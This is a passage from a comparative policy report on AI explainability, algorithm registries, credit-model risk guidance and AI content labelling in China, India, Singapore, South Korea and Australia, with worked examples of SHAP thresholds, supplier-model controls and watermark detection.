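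It isn't clear what would have satisfied the court. The platform could have disclosed the detector's score for the post, its threshold and its error rate on short, informal texts. It might also have identified the sentences that raised the score and shown that the score fell without them. If the detector was a large neural network, the platform probably couldn't have explained the result completely. The ruling is sensible given this limit, because a platform loses the right to impose a penalty it can't justify.

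The decision is a limited precedent. China IP Law Update explains that model cases guide other courts but don't bind them, and this one carries less authority than a case selected by the Supreme People's Court. Tang also won under the platform's contract rather than Article 24, so a loan applicant couldn't be sure of the same result.

### Campaigns and voluntary disclosure

The government also pressures platforms through temporary campaigns. Legal Daily (2024) reported that four agencies began one on 24 November 2024 that would run until 14 February 2025. Its targets included manipulated rankings, higher prices for loyal customers, algorithms that harm delivery workers, and feeds that keep showing people the same kind of content.

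Platforms disclosed much more about their algorithms around this time. In *平台算法从“黑箱”走向透明*, a newspaper's review of the trend in 2025, 王 reports that the delivery company Meituan published information about how it allocates orders. Weibo, which regulators had summoned for a meeting, began adding short explanatory labels to topics on its hot-search list. The timing suggests the campaign had an effect, although Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, had also faced public controversies.

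Douyin opened a website about its algorithms in March 2025 and later added an interactive demonstration, as Huanqiu's *抖音上线“算法体验”小程序* describes. Visitors can play a fictional user and watch the system select videos. In one step, a "two-tower" model turns the user and each video into separate lists of numbers. It then multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results. For a user at (0.9, 0.2), a cooking video at (0.8, 0.1) scores 0.74 and a football video at (0.1, 0.9) scores 0.27, so the cooking video is the better match. Real lists are much longer, and the individual numbers usually don't stand for anything with a name.

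Visitors learn far more from the demonstration than from Weibo's registry entry. They can move a slider that adds randomness and see the recommendations become more varied. But the recommendations are for an invented person, so users still can't find out why Douyin keeps showing them videos about debt.

The Chinese system therefore informs users as well as the state, but gives them different information. The state gets the dataset lists and the self-assessments, and officials who handle them must keep commercial secrets confidential. Users get notices, an off switch and control over tags, and since 2025 some have had better general descriptions than the registry offers. Users rarely get the reason for a particular result, and the filing forms don't appear to give it to the state either.

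Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, released in September 2025 under the CAC's guidance, treats poor explainability as a risk built into AI models, because engineers can't easily correct a fault they can't trace or assign responsibility for it. It calls for developers to keep improving explainability. But the framework isn't binding and doesn't specify how faithful an explanation must be, so a developer can endorse it without changing anything.

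### Human-like AI

Rules on AI companions, which took effect on 15 July 2026, extend the filing system. They cover services that imitate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction, but not customer service, work assistants and similar tools. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) notes that the new rules supplement the earlier ones, so providers must still meet the filing and transparency duties from 2022.

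The full text is available in a Japanese translation, City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Providers must file their algorithms, and the CAC's offices will check the filed documents every year. A provider must also submit a safety assessment when it launches a companion, or when the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Among other things, the assessment covers how the provider handles training data, how it detects users in crisis, and the ages of its users. App stores must check that a companion's assessment and filing are complete.

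Providers must tell users that they are talking to a machine and give them a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. None of the 32 articles entitles users to know why the system treated them as it did. A provider must identify minors and switch them to a restricted mode. If the software mistakes a 30-year-old for a child, the user can complain and must get an answer, but the provider doesn't have to reveal the basis for the classification. The user might seek an explanation under Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law, if losing access to an AI companion counts as a major influence.

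Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reported that the major AI apps Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao had recently suspended their "AI agent features". In Chinese apps this term often refers to chat characters that users create, so the suspensions may have little bearing on agents that shop or write code. But they suggest that some companies would rather withdraw a feature than meet the new requirements for it.

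### Whether a regulator can verify a filing

An inspector with access to the company's systems can verify a lot. They can check the code that feeds data into a model to see whether it receives biometric information. For a simple formula like Weibo's, they could recalculate the list from the previous day's logs and look for topics that were ranked incorrectly. Any mismatch would suggest that the description was false or that someone changed the list by hand.

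A deep recommender is harder to check because the filed description leaves out most of what determines its behaviour. "We match users' interests with the features of videos" is true of practically every two-tower model, including one that has learned to show gambling content to people in debt. The inspector could confirm the whole filing and miss this. A model that retrains daily on new clicks may also behave quite differently a month later, even though the filing is still accurate.

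Testing specific behaviour would be more productive. To look for unfair pricing, inspectors could create 1,000 pairs of accounts that differ only in how much they have spent, then compare the prices offered for the same hotel rooms. To check whether the off switch works, they could use it on accounts with very different histories and see whether the feeds become alike. Inspectors can run these tests without understanding how the model works, and other inspectors can repeat them.

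The CAC's tests of language models follow this approach, but they can easily miss rare failures. If a chatbot gives a prohibited answer in one conversation out of 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 conversations has a 37% chance of containing none. The company also sets up the test accounts, so it could apply stricter filters to them than to ordinary ones. Inspectors should repeat some of the tests from accounts the company doesn't know about.

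Inspectors also need the skills to interpret what they receive. Sheehan and Du cite a report of a meeting at which employees of ByteDance, Douyin's owner, had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to CAC officials. The meeting took place in the registry's early days, and the officials have handled many more filings since.

### What the registry is for

Sheehan and Du saw the early registry as a base for later regulation. Officials did not yet know what information they needed, they argued, but could learn from even thin filings where to demand more. They compared the registry with China's early internet controls, which outsiders dismissed as clumsy but the government gradually made effective. The later demands for test questions, keyword lists and access before launch fit this prediction well.

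They also compared the filings with model cards, short documents that some AI developers publish about their models. Model cards typically report how well a model performs, sometimes for different groups of people, so outsiders can look for bias. China's registry concentrates on security, and the government alone decides what counts as a risk, which is consistent with public entries that tell users very little.

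Researchers disagree about how much power the system gives the state over generative AI. Bit Wise contrasts the views of Sheehan and the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang. Zhang reported lawyers' observations that many firms now merely register their assessments and don't need a licence. Sheehan argued that regulators turned registration into something like licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied. The interviews support Sheehan's reading for public chatbots, since officials can keep a model offline through repeated rounds of testing. "Registration" still seems accurate for ordinary recommendation algorithms, which companies file after launch.

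One lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling with the number of filings and considering limiting the full procedure to high-risk models. In August 2024, the agency's head promised to reduce the cost to companies. By that month, 190 models had completed the process. The CAC doesn't publish unsuccessful or abandoned applications, so outsiders can't calculate how often it has kept a model off the market.

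## India and Singapore: explainability in proportion to risk

The central banks of India and Singapore are concerned with whether lenders have their own models under control, whereas China's algorithm filing applies to services that could sway public opinion. Both central banks expect each lender to decide how explainable a model needs to be and to require more explainability from the models that matter most. India's draft guidance would also let a lender use a model that nobody can fully explain, if the lender adds compensating controls.

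A lender can nearly always comply with rules like these, and the standard it chooses largely determines how much anyone learns about why a model refused an applicant.

### "Understandable by Design"

The phrase comes from a committee that the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), India's central bank, announced in December 2024. In August 2025 RBI published the committee's report on responsible AI in finance, known as FREE-AI. It contains seven principles, or "sutras", and 26 recommendations. The sixth sutra, "Understandable by Design", treats understandability as a core design feature and calls for disclosures and for the organisations that deploy AI to understand its outcomes.

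A bank could follow this sutra without telling applicants anything about their own cases, as long as its staff knew why the model refused people. But the FREE-AI report also says customers should know when they are dealing with AI, be able to switch to a human and have a way to complain about AI decisions. The committee also considered it desirable for lenders to let customers challenge these decisions and seek clarification.

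India's IT ministry adopted the seven sutras, with changes, in its AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025, which are voluntary and cover the whole economy. Its version of the sixth sutra calls for explanations that users and regulators can understand, as far as this is technically feasible. The ministry widened the audience for explanations but added a limit much like South Korea's.

The FREE-AI report suggests sorting AI uses by risk. Summarising documents would be low risk, a customer chatbot medium and credit underwriting high. Auditors would examine high-risk systems in detail and check whether their loan decisions were explainable. Independent experts would audit the riskiest or most complex systems.

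However, the committee wanted lighter compliance for AI models used for small loans, for example those under ₹100,000 (roughly $1,000). It argued that current expectations, particularly on model validation, can deter lenders from serving first-time borrowers. Decisions would still have to be explainable enough to rule out discrimination.

This shows a problem with proportionality. A ₹60,000 loan is a small risk to the bank, but it may determine whether a tailor can buy a sewing machine. If the bank measures risk by loan size, its poorest applicants will get the least carefully tested explanations.

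### What a refused applicant in India can ask for

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 doesn't give people a right to reasons for an automated decision. If a bank processes someone's data with their consent, that person can ask for a summary of the data and how the bank processes it, and for the names of other companies that received the data. Someone refused a loan could use this to find and correct a wrong entry, but the bank wouldn't have to tell them whether the entry affected the decision.

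The Act also requires companies to ensure that data they are likely to use in decisions about people is complete, accurate and consistent. Under rules from November 2025, companies that the government designates as "significant" must check that their algorithmic software is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. The same rules gave companies 18 months to prepare for most of their duties, so the individual rights are due to begin in May 2027.

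An older banking rule is more useful to the borrower. In 2007 the RBI extended its fair practices code so that banks would give the main reasons in writing for rejecting any loan application, whatever its size. The code refers to the reasons that, in the bank's opinion, led to the rejection. A loan officer who remembers the case can state those reasons directly, but a bank that uses a model made of 500 decision trees has to run SHAP or a similar tool before it can form an opinion, and its choice of tool can change the answer.

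### The RBI's draft on model risk

On 24 June 2026 RBI (2026) invited comments on draft guidance about the risks of using models. The draft covered all models, including AI and models from outside suppliers, whereas a 2024 draft had covered only models used in credit.

The RBI issued the final guidance on 3 December, according to EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* (2026). The article confirms that the guidance kept several of the draft's main features, including independent validation of suppliers' models and yearly reviews of risk ratings. It doesn't mention explainability thresholds, so the RBI may have changed the draft's wording on them.

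The RBI's June draft, *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026), applies to banks, finance companies and credit bureaus, among others. It defines a model broadly enough to include a spreadsheet that calculates loan rates, so a bank can't avoid the guidance by calling its scoring system a "tool". But the draft says what lenders "should" do, and the RBI's binding directions prevail if the two conflict.

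Paragraph 7 of the draft defines explainability as a model's ability to express the "important factors influencing its results, in a way that is understandable", but doesn't say who must be able to understand them. The FREE-AI glossary has nearly the same definition but specifies that the factors must be understandable to humans. Under the draft's wording, a bank could argue that a model is explainable because a validator understands a chart of 30 SHAP values, even if the chart is useless to an applicant.

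The word "influencing" is more demanding. A supervisor could argue that it requires a faithful explanation, although the draft contains no test of faithfulness.

### Thresholds and compensating controls

Under paragraph 54 of the draft, lenders are to define explainability and transparency thresholds for all their AI models, with higher thresholds for models that drive material decisions or significantly affect customers. The draft provides no scale, minimum or example, so one lender might express its threshold as a percentage and another might write "the main drivers are known to the business".

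Where "full explainability is not achievable", the paragraph calls for compensating controls. The examples include:

- more thorough and more frequent validation
- ways to check the model's outputs before anyone uses them
- continuous monitoring
- restrictions on how the bank uses the model

The draft ties these controls to whether a full explanation is possible, not to the bank's own threshold. Read literally, it would require extra controls for a forest of 500 decision trees even at a bank with a very low threshold, because SHAP doesn't fully explain such a model. But the draft doesn't define "full", and a bank could argue that a model is explainable enough once it meets the threshold. The RBI could settle this by requiring extra controls for every model that people can't read directly.

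The RBI's draft gives lenders better incentives than South Korea's feasibility clause, which may reward a bank for choosing an opaque model. Under the draft, being hard to explain counts towards placing a model in a higher risk tier, which brings closer scrutiny, and the bank must also add controls. A bank that can get the same accuracy from a points table would save a lot of work by using one.

### When a supplier discloses too little

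Two paragraphs on outside suppliers are hard to reconcile. Under paragraph 48, contracts should give the bank enough technical documentation to validate the model. Under paragraph 51, if a supplier doesn't disclose adequate information about an AI model, the bank should identify the resulting risks and mitigate them, for example by limiting use.

A strict supervisor could conclude that a bank should never have signed a contract without the documentation, while a lenient one could accept a note listing what the supplier kept secret and some limits on use. The *Brief on RBI’s Draft Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Indian industry body DSCI, sets out both requirements in turn and describes restricting use as one possible response.

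The lenient reading is probably the practical one, because an Indian cooperative bank cannot make a large AI developer reveal its training data. That reading is also much less strict than the United Arab Emirates' standard for suppliers' models. The value of paragraph 51 therefore depends on how tightly the bank limits the model's use.

### Singapore's guidelines

Singapore's central bank, MAS, proposed AI risk guidelines in November 2025. Financial institutions would list their AI systems and rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the institution relied on it. The rating would determine how strict the controls had to be, including those on transparency and explainability. Like the RBI, MAS proposed no numerical standard for an adequate explanation.

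The final guidelines of October 2026 apply to every financial institution and every AI technology. Firms must meet the expectations by October 2027, according to Compliance Week's *Singapore regulator tells financial firms to tighten AI oversight* (2026), although Xinhua reported that they can do so in phases. MAS accepts that firms will take different approaches in proportion to their risks, according to Central Banking's *Singapore issues guidelines for ‘responsible use’ of AI* (2026). These news reports don't describe the final wording on explainability.

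The closest thing to a right to reasons is in an older MAS document, the 2018 FEAT principles (fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency). They encourage firms to tell customers, on request, what data went into an AI-driven decision about them and how the data affected it. Explaining the data's effect is closer to Quebec's "factors that led to the decision" than to Brazil's "criteria and procedures". But the principles are voluntary, so a borrower who is refused a loan can't enforce them.

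In March 2026 MindForge, a group of financial firms that works with MAS, published a handbook on putting AI risk management into practice. Such a handbook can save a small insurer from inventing its own procedures. It also gives the industry influence over what counts as normal practice, and a supervisor who later finds the usual explanations inadequate may have to argue with the whole industry.

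In March 2024, Singapore's privacy regulator issued advisory guidelines on the use of personal data in AI systems that make recommendations or decisions. The guidelines encourage companies to tell people what kinds of data a system uses, why the data are relevant and which details are more likely to influence the result. A bank could write, "Recent missed payments affect your score more than old ones." This is more informative than a list of inputs, but the bank could send the same sentence to every applicant. Singapore's data protection law lets people ask for their data and how an organisation has used or disclosed it in the past year, but it contains no specific right to an explanation of an automated decision.

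### AI Verify

Singapore also offers companies free software, AI Verify, for testing their models. The government launched it in 2022 and released it as open source the next year. It combines technical tests with a checklist of processes, and it uses SHAP for explainability. A bank that runs it on a credit-scoring model gets a chart showing which inputs contributed most to the predictions.

AI Verify makes an analysis easier to repeat, but two people will get the same chart only if they use the same data, including SHAP's reference population.

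The toolkit doesn't set a pass mark for explainability, so a bank can attach the chart to its file regardless of what the chart shows. This fits the toolkit's purpose of helping companies demonstrate what they have done. A supervisor who treated the chart as proof that a model was explainable would be going well beyond that purpose.

The FREE-AI committee recommended a similar toolkit for India. It would be voluntary, an industry body would maintain it, and it would help smaller lenders check their models for accuracy, fairness and transparency. The committee added that lenders using the toolkit would still be responsible for their models.

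### A tree-based credit score under both regimes

Suppose a bank builds a credit scorer with 500 boosted trees and 30 inputs, and uses it to refuse applications automatically. The table shows what the bank would produce in each country. The Indian column follows the June draft except where it mentions the fair practices code, and the Singaporean column follows the November proposals and the FEAT principles.

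| Step | India | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Design | A written purpose, with the costs and benefits of using the model | Reasons for the choice of algorithm and inputs |
| Inventory | An entry naming the owner, developer, validator, approver and risk tier | An entry in the bank's list of AI systems |
| Risk rating | A tier based on materiality, complexity, reliance and autonomy | A rating based on impact, complexity and reliance |
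| Explainability | The bank's threshold and any compensating controls | A level of explainability that suits the rating |
| Testing | An independent validation report, sent to the board's risk committee within three months | Test results and a review before launch |
| Refusal letter | The main reasons in writing, under the fair practices code | On request, the data used and how they affected the decision |
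| After launch | Monitoring results, a log of changes and regular human review of decisions | Monitoring results and records of changes |

The Indian bank would have to put this model in a high tier. Under paragraph 20 of the draft, lenders should not let one factor dilute another, so they can't give an important model a low rating just because its design is simple. The board's risk committee would then approve the launch.

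Most of these documents are for the bank and its supervisor. The draft does require lenders to tell people that they are dealing with AI, explain the system's limitations and offer a human on request, but only for models that have an "interface with customers or external users". A credit-scoring model behind an ordinary application form arguably has no such interface, so applicants might not be told about the model that refused their loan, even if they are told that the lender's chatbot is AI.

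The explainability threshold is the hardest item to judge. For example, a bank might require the five largest SHAP values to make up at least 80% of the total for each refusal. Suppose one applicant's five largest values are 0.20, 0.12, 0.08, 0.04 and 0.03, and the other 25 inputs add up to 0.05. The top five make up 0.47 out of 0.52, or 90%, so the explanation passes. But the threshold measures only how concentrated the SHAP values are, not whether they are accurate.

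Another bank uses the same model but sets a different threshold. It takes 500 refusals, changes the two factors named in each letter to values typical of approved customers, and runs the model again. The bank requires at least 90% of the refusals to become approvals, but only 310 (62%) do, so the model fails the test.

The failure shows that many applicants could fix everything in their letter and still not get a loan. The letters may still have been true, because some applicants have four or five separate problems. The bank could name more factors, or add a counterfactual that it has checked on the model. Both would take very little work for a tree-based scorer.

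Both banks could claim to have followed paragraph 54, but only one has learned whether its explanations work. The RBI could improve the guidance without dictating a method by asking lenders to choose at least one threshold based on changing the stated reasons and rerunning the model.

### A supplier's language model under both regimes

Now suppose the bank rents a language model to read business plans and recommend whether to lend. The supplier doesn't disclose the training data or the model's original reasoning text, and it updates the model every few months. Under the Indian draft, the bank would need to produce roughly the following:

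1. A due diligence report on the supplier, the soundness of the model and the quality of the data, as far as the bank can find out.
2. A contract with technical documentation, audit rights for the bank and the RBI, and arrangements for leaving the supplier.
3. A record of what the supplier won't disclose, the risks this creates and the limits the bank has put on the model's use.
4. Its own validation report, even if the supplier provides a certificate.
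5. An explainability threshold for this use, with compensating controls for whatever the bank can't explain.
6. Results of tests for invented facts, manipulation, unfair treatment and unstable answers.
7. A procedure for retesting when the supplier changes the model.
8. Arrangements for human oversight, including a way to override the model or switch it off.

In Singapore the bank would also be responsible for the results. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reported that this responsibility covers AI that third parties develop, operate or provide. The inventory entry, risk rating and tests from the earlier table would also apply. AI Verify's SHAP test is of little use here because it is designed for models that classify things or predict numbers. Singapore's separate toolkit for language models, Project Moonshot, mainly tests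 the quality and safety of what they write, not whether they give accurate reasons for a decision.

The third item in the Indian list matters most to applicants. If the bank uses the language model only to extract facts, its decisions become much easier to explain. The model might report monthly sales of ₹240,000, which an employee could check against page four of the business plan. The bank could then feed the figure into its tree-based scorer and explain the decision in the usual way. This would lose any accuracy the language model gained from reading the plan as a whole, so the bank should measure the loss.

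A bank that keeps the model's recommendations has to rely on other controls. If it receives 1,000 plans a month and an officer spends ten minutes checking each recommendation, the checks take about 167 hours a month, or roughly one full-time job. Most banks can afford this, but the officer has to assess each recommendation properly. Under paragraph 61 of the draft, lenders are to consider automation bias and decision fatigue, both of which are likely in an officer who has read 40 business plans that day.

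Checking a sample takes less staff time. The FREE-AI report mentions human checks on about 1% of AI decisions as a way to detect a model that is slowly getting worse. For this bank that would be ten plans a month. If 5% of the recommendations were wrong, a month's sample would have a 60% chance of containing no errors. Over a year the bank would almost certainly find some, but by then the model would have produced about 600 wrong recommendations. The same staff would be better used checking a larger sample in the weeks after each update.

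The bank could also keep 200 old business plans and run them through every new version of the model. If 24 recommendations changed after an update, the bank would know that the model now treated about one plan in eight differently, but not why. Under paragraph 42, a material change triggers validation and approval again, and the bank defines what counts as material, just as it sets its own threshold for explainability.

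None of these controls provides the reasons for a particular refusal, but the fair practices code expects the Indian bank to give the main ones. The bank would have to either test possible reasons by removing facts from the plan and running the model again, or have an officer make the decision and write down their own reasons. The second option is more honest if the officer really does decide.

### Controls for agents

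In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework for AI agents, which are language models that can also take actions. It recommends limiting in advance what an agent can do and access, and having people approve its most consequential actions. It also recommends telling users what the agent can do and whom to contact if something goes wrong.

MAS and financial firms have made a more specific proposal in a white paper on "Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime" (SAFR), described in Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026). Before an agent acts, a checkpoint records the proposed action and verifies that it is within set limits. Firms have tested the idea in areas including payments, wealth management and compliance reviews. *MAS partners finance industry players to develop safeguards for AI agents* (Lim,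 2026) reports that the proposal came out of MAS's BuildFin.ai programme.

This is a compensating control that doesn't depend on interpretability. If an agent with a limit of S$5,000 tries to pay S$8,000, the checkpoint can block the payment without anyone knowing why the agent attempted it. But an agent may refuse a loan for an absurd reason and still be within its limits. The log would show an inspector that the refusal was authorised, and the applicant would still have no explanation.

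The final MAS guidelines leave room for more rules on agents. Tan (2026) reported in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* that MAS will consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance would be useful.

### What firms do now

The best evidence on Indian practice is an RBI survey from early 2025 of 612 banks, finance companies and similar institutions, which held close to 90% of the sector's assets. Only 127 of them, or about 21%, were using or developing AI. The FREE-AI report gives these figures for the 127:

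| Practice | Share of AI users |
|---|---|
| Periodic retraining of models | 37% |
| Checks for bias and fairness | 35% |
| A human in the loop | 28% |
| Monitoring for changes in data or model behaviour | 21% |
| Audit logs | 18% |
| SHAP, LIME or similar tools | 15% |
| Regular audits | 14% |

Fifteen per cent is about 19 institutions. That share is less alarming given that most respondents relied on simple rules or moderately complex models, and a bank can explain its own rules without SHAP. It would be more useful to know how many of the institutions with complex models used such tools, but the survey doesn't show this.

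The low figure for audit logs is more worrying. Even a simple system needs a record of what it decided and on what data, because without one nobody can investigate a complaint. Compensating controls also depend on monitoring, and only 14% of the AI users monitored performance in real time. The bias checks took place only during development. Many Indian lenders would therefore have to build the controls that paragraph 54 relies on.

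The RBI also surveyed 76 institutions in more depth and interviewed technology executives at 55 of them. The institutions preferred simpler models partly because these were easier to control and explain. Two thirds were exploring generative AI, but mostly for internal experiments and basic customer support. They hesitated to use it in services for customers partly because it lacked explainability. This suggests that lenders were fairly cautious even before the draft, though the interviews took place in 2025 and competition may have made them less cautious since.

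The FREE-AI report shows how uncertain risk ratings can be. When it describes the most common uses of AI in the same survey, it includes credit underwriting among functions that "typically involved lower risks", but it later lists credit underwriting as high risk. About 80 of the 583 AI applications in the survey were for underwriting. If the committee could describe the same activity in both ways, a bank could easily choose the rating that costs less to comply with.

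The evidence from Singapore is less numerical. In 2024, MAS reviewed how selected banks managed AI risk, and it published its observations that December. Banks used methods such as SHAP to identify the inputs that mattered. Some asked developers to build a simpler model for comparison and show that the complex one performed better. Where suppliers disclosed little, banks ran their own additional tests. Because MAS chose which banks to review, their practices may be better than those of a small insurer or finance company.

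### Letting the lender set the threshold

Supervisors have good reasons for this approach. The RBI's guidance covers both the State Bank of India and tiny cooperative banks. A single standard strict enough for an automated mortgage decision would be excessive for a tool that sorts emails. A required method could also become outdated.

The RBI also wants lenders to use AI to reach more people. TechRadar's *India central bank head says AI can approve loans* reported in August 2026 that Governor Sanjay Malhotra thinks AI can approve borrowers whom humans would have turned down. For example, a street vendor with no credit history might qualify because of two years of digital payments. If the RBI allowed only models that applicants could understand, lenders might approve fewer of these borrowers. But a vendor refused because of a pattern in 5,000 payments would find it especially hard to find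 out why.

Malhotra's answer is to hold banks accountable. *RBI Governor on AI Adoption* (राज, 2026) reports that the governor told bankers that the bank, not the algorithm, is ultimately answerable for decisions. This prevents a bank from blaming its supplier. It helps less when nobody can tell that a decision was wrong, since applicants rarely complain about errors they can't see.

However, lenders have an interest in setting a low threshold, because a high one costs money and might rule out a model the bank has already bought. Different thresholds also make banks hard to compare. If one reports that 98% of its models meet its threshold and another reports 70%, the second may have set its threshold more honestly.

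A lender's controls may also protect the lender better than they protect applicants. Monitoring shows whether approved borrowers repay, so the bank soon notices if its model approves too many bad loans. But the bank can't see whether the applicants its model refuses would have repaid, because it never lends to them. One remedy is to approve a small random sample of applicants just below the approval cutoff and accept that a few will default. If 170 out of 200 repaid, and approved borrowers near the cutoff repaid at about the same rate, the bank would have reason to think it was refusing too many people.

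The Indian draft isn't consistently proportionate either. It expects a board's risk committee to give enhanced oversight to every third-party model, whatever its risk tier. A small bank that licenses ten low-risk models would have to put all of them before the committee, which would then have less time to review the bank's credit model.

Supervisors could fix much of this without abandoning the approach. They could send the same 100 fictional applications to every large lender, ask for the main reasons behind each refusal, then change the facts cited and have the lender rerun its model. If a lender's decisions stayed the same and its scores barely moved, it would have to justify its threshold. The exercise would work for both boosted trees and language models, and smaller lenders could use the results to set their own thresholds.

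The FREE-AI committee has already recommended standard checklists for supervisors who inspect AI systems. Checking only whether a bank has set a threshold will reveal very little, so the checklists should also cover how many models have failed to meet it and what the bank did about them. If a lender has tested 40 models and none has failed, the inspector should look at how the lender chose the threshold.

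## Labels, notices and public registers

Content labels, notices and public registers don't require interpretability. A bank that can't explain its model, for example, can still disclose that it uses one. But each duty has a practical difficulty. A label has to stay attached when people copy the content. An organisation has to know which of its programs influence decisions before it can write a notice. A public register is useful only if agencies enter all their systems and keep the entries current.

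### Content labels in China, India and South Korea

China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025. They build on provisions from 2022 which, according to OCPL's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*, introduced both hidden marks and visible ones, the latter for content likely to confuse the public. The full text, in translation in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), divides the work between AI services, platforms and users. Suppose someone makes a video of a flood with an AI service and posts it on a short-video app:

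1. The AI service adds a visible notice to the opening screen or around the player. It also writes its name or code and a reference number into the metadata, which is descriptive information stored in the file.
2. The user declares that the video is AI-generated when posting it.
3. The app checks the metadata. If it finds the mark, it tells viewers that the video is AI-generated. If it finds only the user's declaration, its notice says that the video might be. If it finds neither but detects other traces of AI, its notice says that it suspects so.
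4. The app adds its own name or code to the metadata.

The user can ask the AI service for a copy without the visible notice. The service must first explain the user's duties, and it must keep a log for at least six months. The metadata requirement still seems to apply to this copy, so the app could restore the notice. But if the metadata is gone and the user makes no declaration, the app itself has to detect that the video is AI-generated.

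China's labeling rules don't make detection mandatory. Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* reports that officials wanted to keep costs manageable and chose metadata over complex watermarks to suit what most platforms could do. To save money, the metadata also records only the most recent platform. If a video passes through three apps, an investigator can identify only the third from the file.

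A mandatory national standard sets the format of China's AI labels. According to Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025), it allows the letters "AI" as text, superscript or speech, or as the rhythm short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI".

Platforms had ten days to prepare before India's AI labelling rules took effect on 20 February 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content*. The rules require a prominent label and, where technically possible, permanent metadata or identifiers, according to Open's *Centre Notifies Strict Guidelines to Counter AI Misinformation and Deepfakes*. An October 2025 draft would have required the label to cover at least a tenth of the picture, but the government dropped this requirement.

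Large social media platforms in India must ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic, check the answers by technical means and label synthetic content (Lexplosion, *MeitY notifies Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment*). This is stricter than China's optional detection, but the checks depend on the accuracy of the detectors. A platform that fears penalties may also label genuine videos to be safe, which would make it harder for a witness who filmed a real flood to be believed.

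South Korea gives companies more choice. Article 31 of the AI Basic Act requires them to tell users in advance that they use generative or high-impact AI, and to label generated output. Shin & Kim explain that the advance notice can appear in a contract, on a screen or on a sign at the premises. For the output label, companies can use one that people perceive directly, or a machine-readable mark with a text or voice notice. Deepfakes and similar content must carry a label that people can clearly recognise, according to Asia Business Daily's *When and How Should AI-Generated Content Be Labeled*.

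Under Article 31 of South Korea's AI Framework Act, only AI businesses have to label output, so a person who downloads a labelled video and reposts it has no duty under that article to keep the label. Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* reports that the ministry wanted the minimum necessary regulation.

| | China | India | South Korea |
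|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes | Synthetic audio and visual content | Output of generative AI |
| Visible label | Where the public could be confused | Required | Required for deepfakes, otherwise one of two options |
| Metadata or other hidden mark | Metadata required, watermarks encouraged | Where technically possible | Optional, and needs an accompanying notice |
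| Who must act | AI services, platforms and users who publish | Services for creating or sharing content, with extra duties for large platforms | AI businesses |

A loan applicant whose refusal letter came from a language model might not see a label in any of these countries. India's rules concern audio-visual content (Remfry & Sagar, *India*, 2026). In China, the bank could ask its AI service for unlabelled text, and the user's duty to declare AI content applies to publishing online, which presumably excludes a private letter. In South Korea, the bank could argue that it only uses the AI and doesn't provide it. But a label would matter less to the applicant than the reason for the refusal.

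### How well labels survive copying

A mark stored in an image's metadata can disappear without anyone trying to remove it. Platforms routinely make smaller copies of the images people upload, and each copy is a new file that lacks the mark unless the platform's software carries the metadata over.

In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with standard provenance metadata to eight large platforms. Only YouTube gave viewers any indication that the video was artificial, in the video's description. The publication Indicator ran a larger audit at about the same time and found that platforms had labelled only around 30% of 516 AI-generated posts. Some platforms had lost the metadata, but a platform can also keep the metadata without showing viewers a label.

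These tests are a year old and didn't cover Chinese apps. According to Geopolitechs, the head of the technology bureau at China's internet regulator says the major platforms there complied quickly and labelling has grown rapidly. That official is responsible for the system, so an independent audit like Indicator's would be more convincing.

At a labelling rate of 30%, viewers learn very little from the absence of a label. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 videos in a feed are AI-generated, and the platform labels 30 of them and no genuine ones. Of the 970 unlabelled videos, 70 are AI-generated, or about 7%, compared with 10% of the whole feed. If the platform labelled 95 of the 100, only 5 of the 905 unlabelled videos would be AI-generated, and the absence of a label would be fairly good evidence that a video was real.

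A watermark can last longer than metadata because it is part of the content itself. In a method for text that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, the software sorts the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words before the model writes each word, and nudges the model towards the green ones. The sorting looks random but anyone with the right key can repeat it and count the green words. If half the vocabulary is green and a text of T words contains g green ones, the test score is

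z = (g − T/2) / √(T/4)

With 130 green words out of 200, the score is 4.2. Fewer than one in 50,000 ordinary texts of that length would score that high. If someone quotes only 20 of the words and 13 are green, the proportion is the same but the score is 1.3, and about 13% of ordinary 20-word passages contain at least that many green words. The watermark is still there, but the passage is too short for reliable detection. Standard phrases such as "we regret to inform you" make detection harder still, because the model has few alternative words.

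Image watermarks generally survive ordinary compression and resizing better than metadata does, but researchers have repeatedly defeated them deliberately. China and India both ban removing labels, which gives the authorities grounds to charge forgers but doesn't make watermarks harder to defeat. Labels are therefore most reliable on content from people who weren't trying to deceive anyone. They still inform viewers, especially about realistic videos made as jokes that others passed on as news.

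### Australia's duty to update the privacy policy

From 10 December 2026, Australian organisations must describe certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. The privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), set out the test in May in OAIC's *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026). The duty applies if:

- the organisation has arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something substantially and directly related to making it
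- the decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect someone's rights or interests
- the program uses personal information about that person

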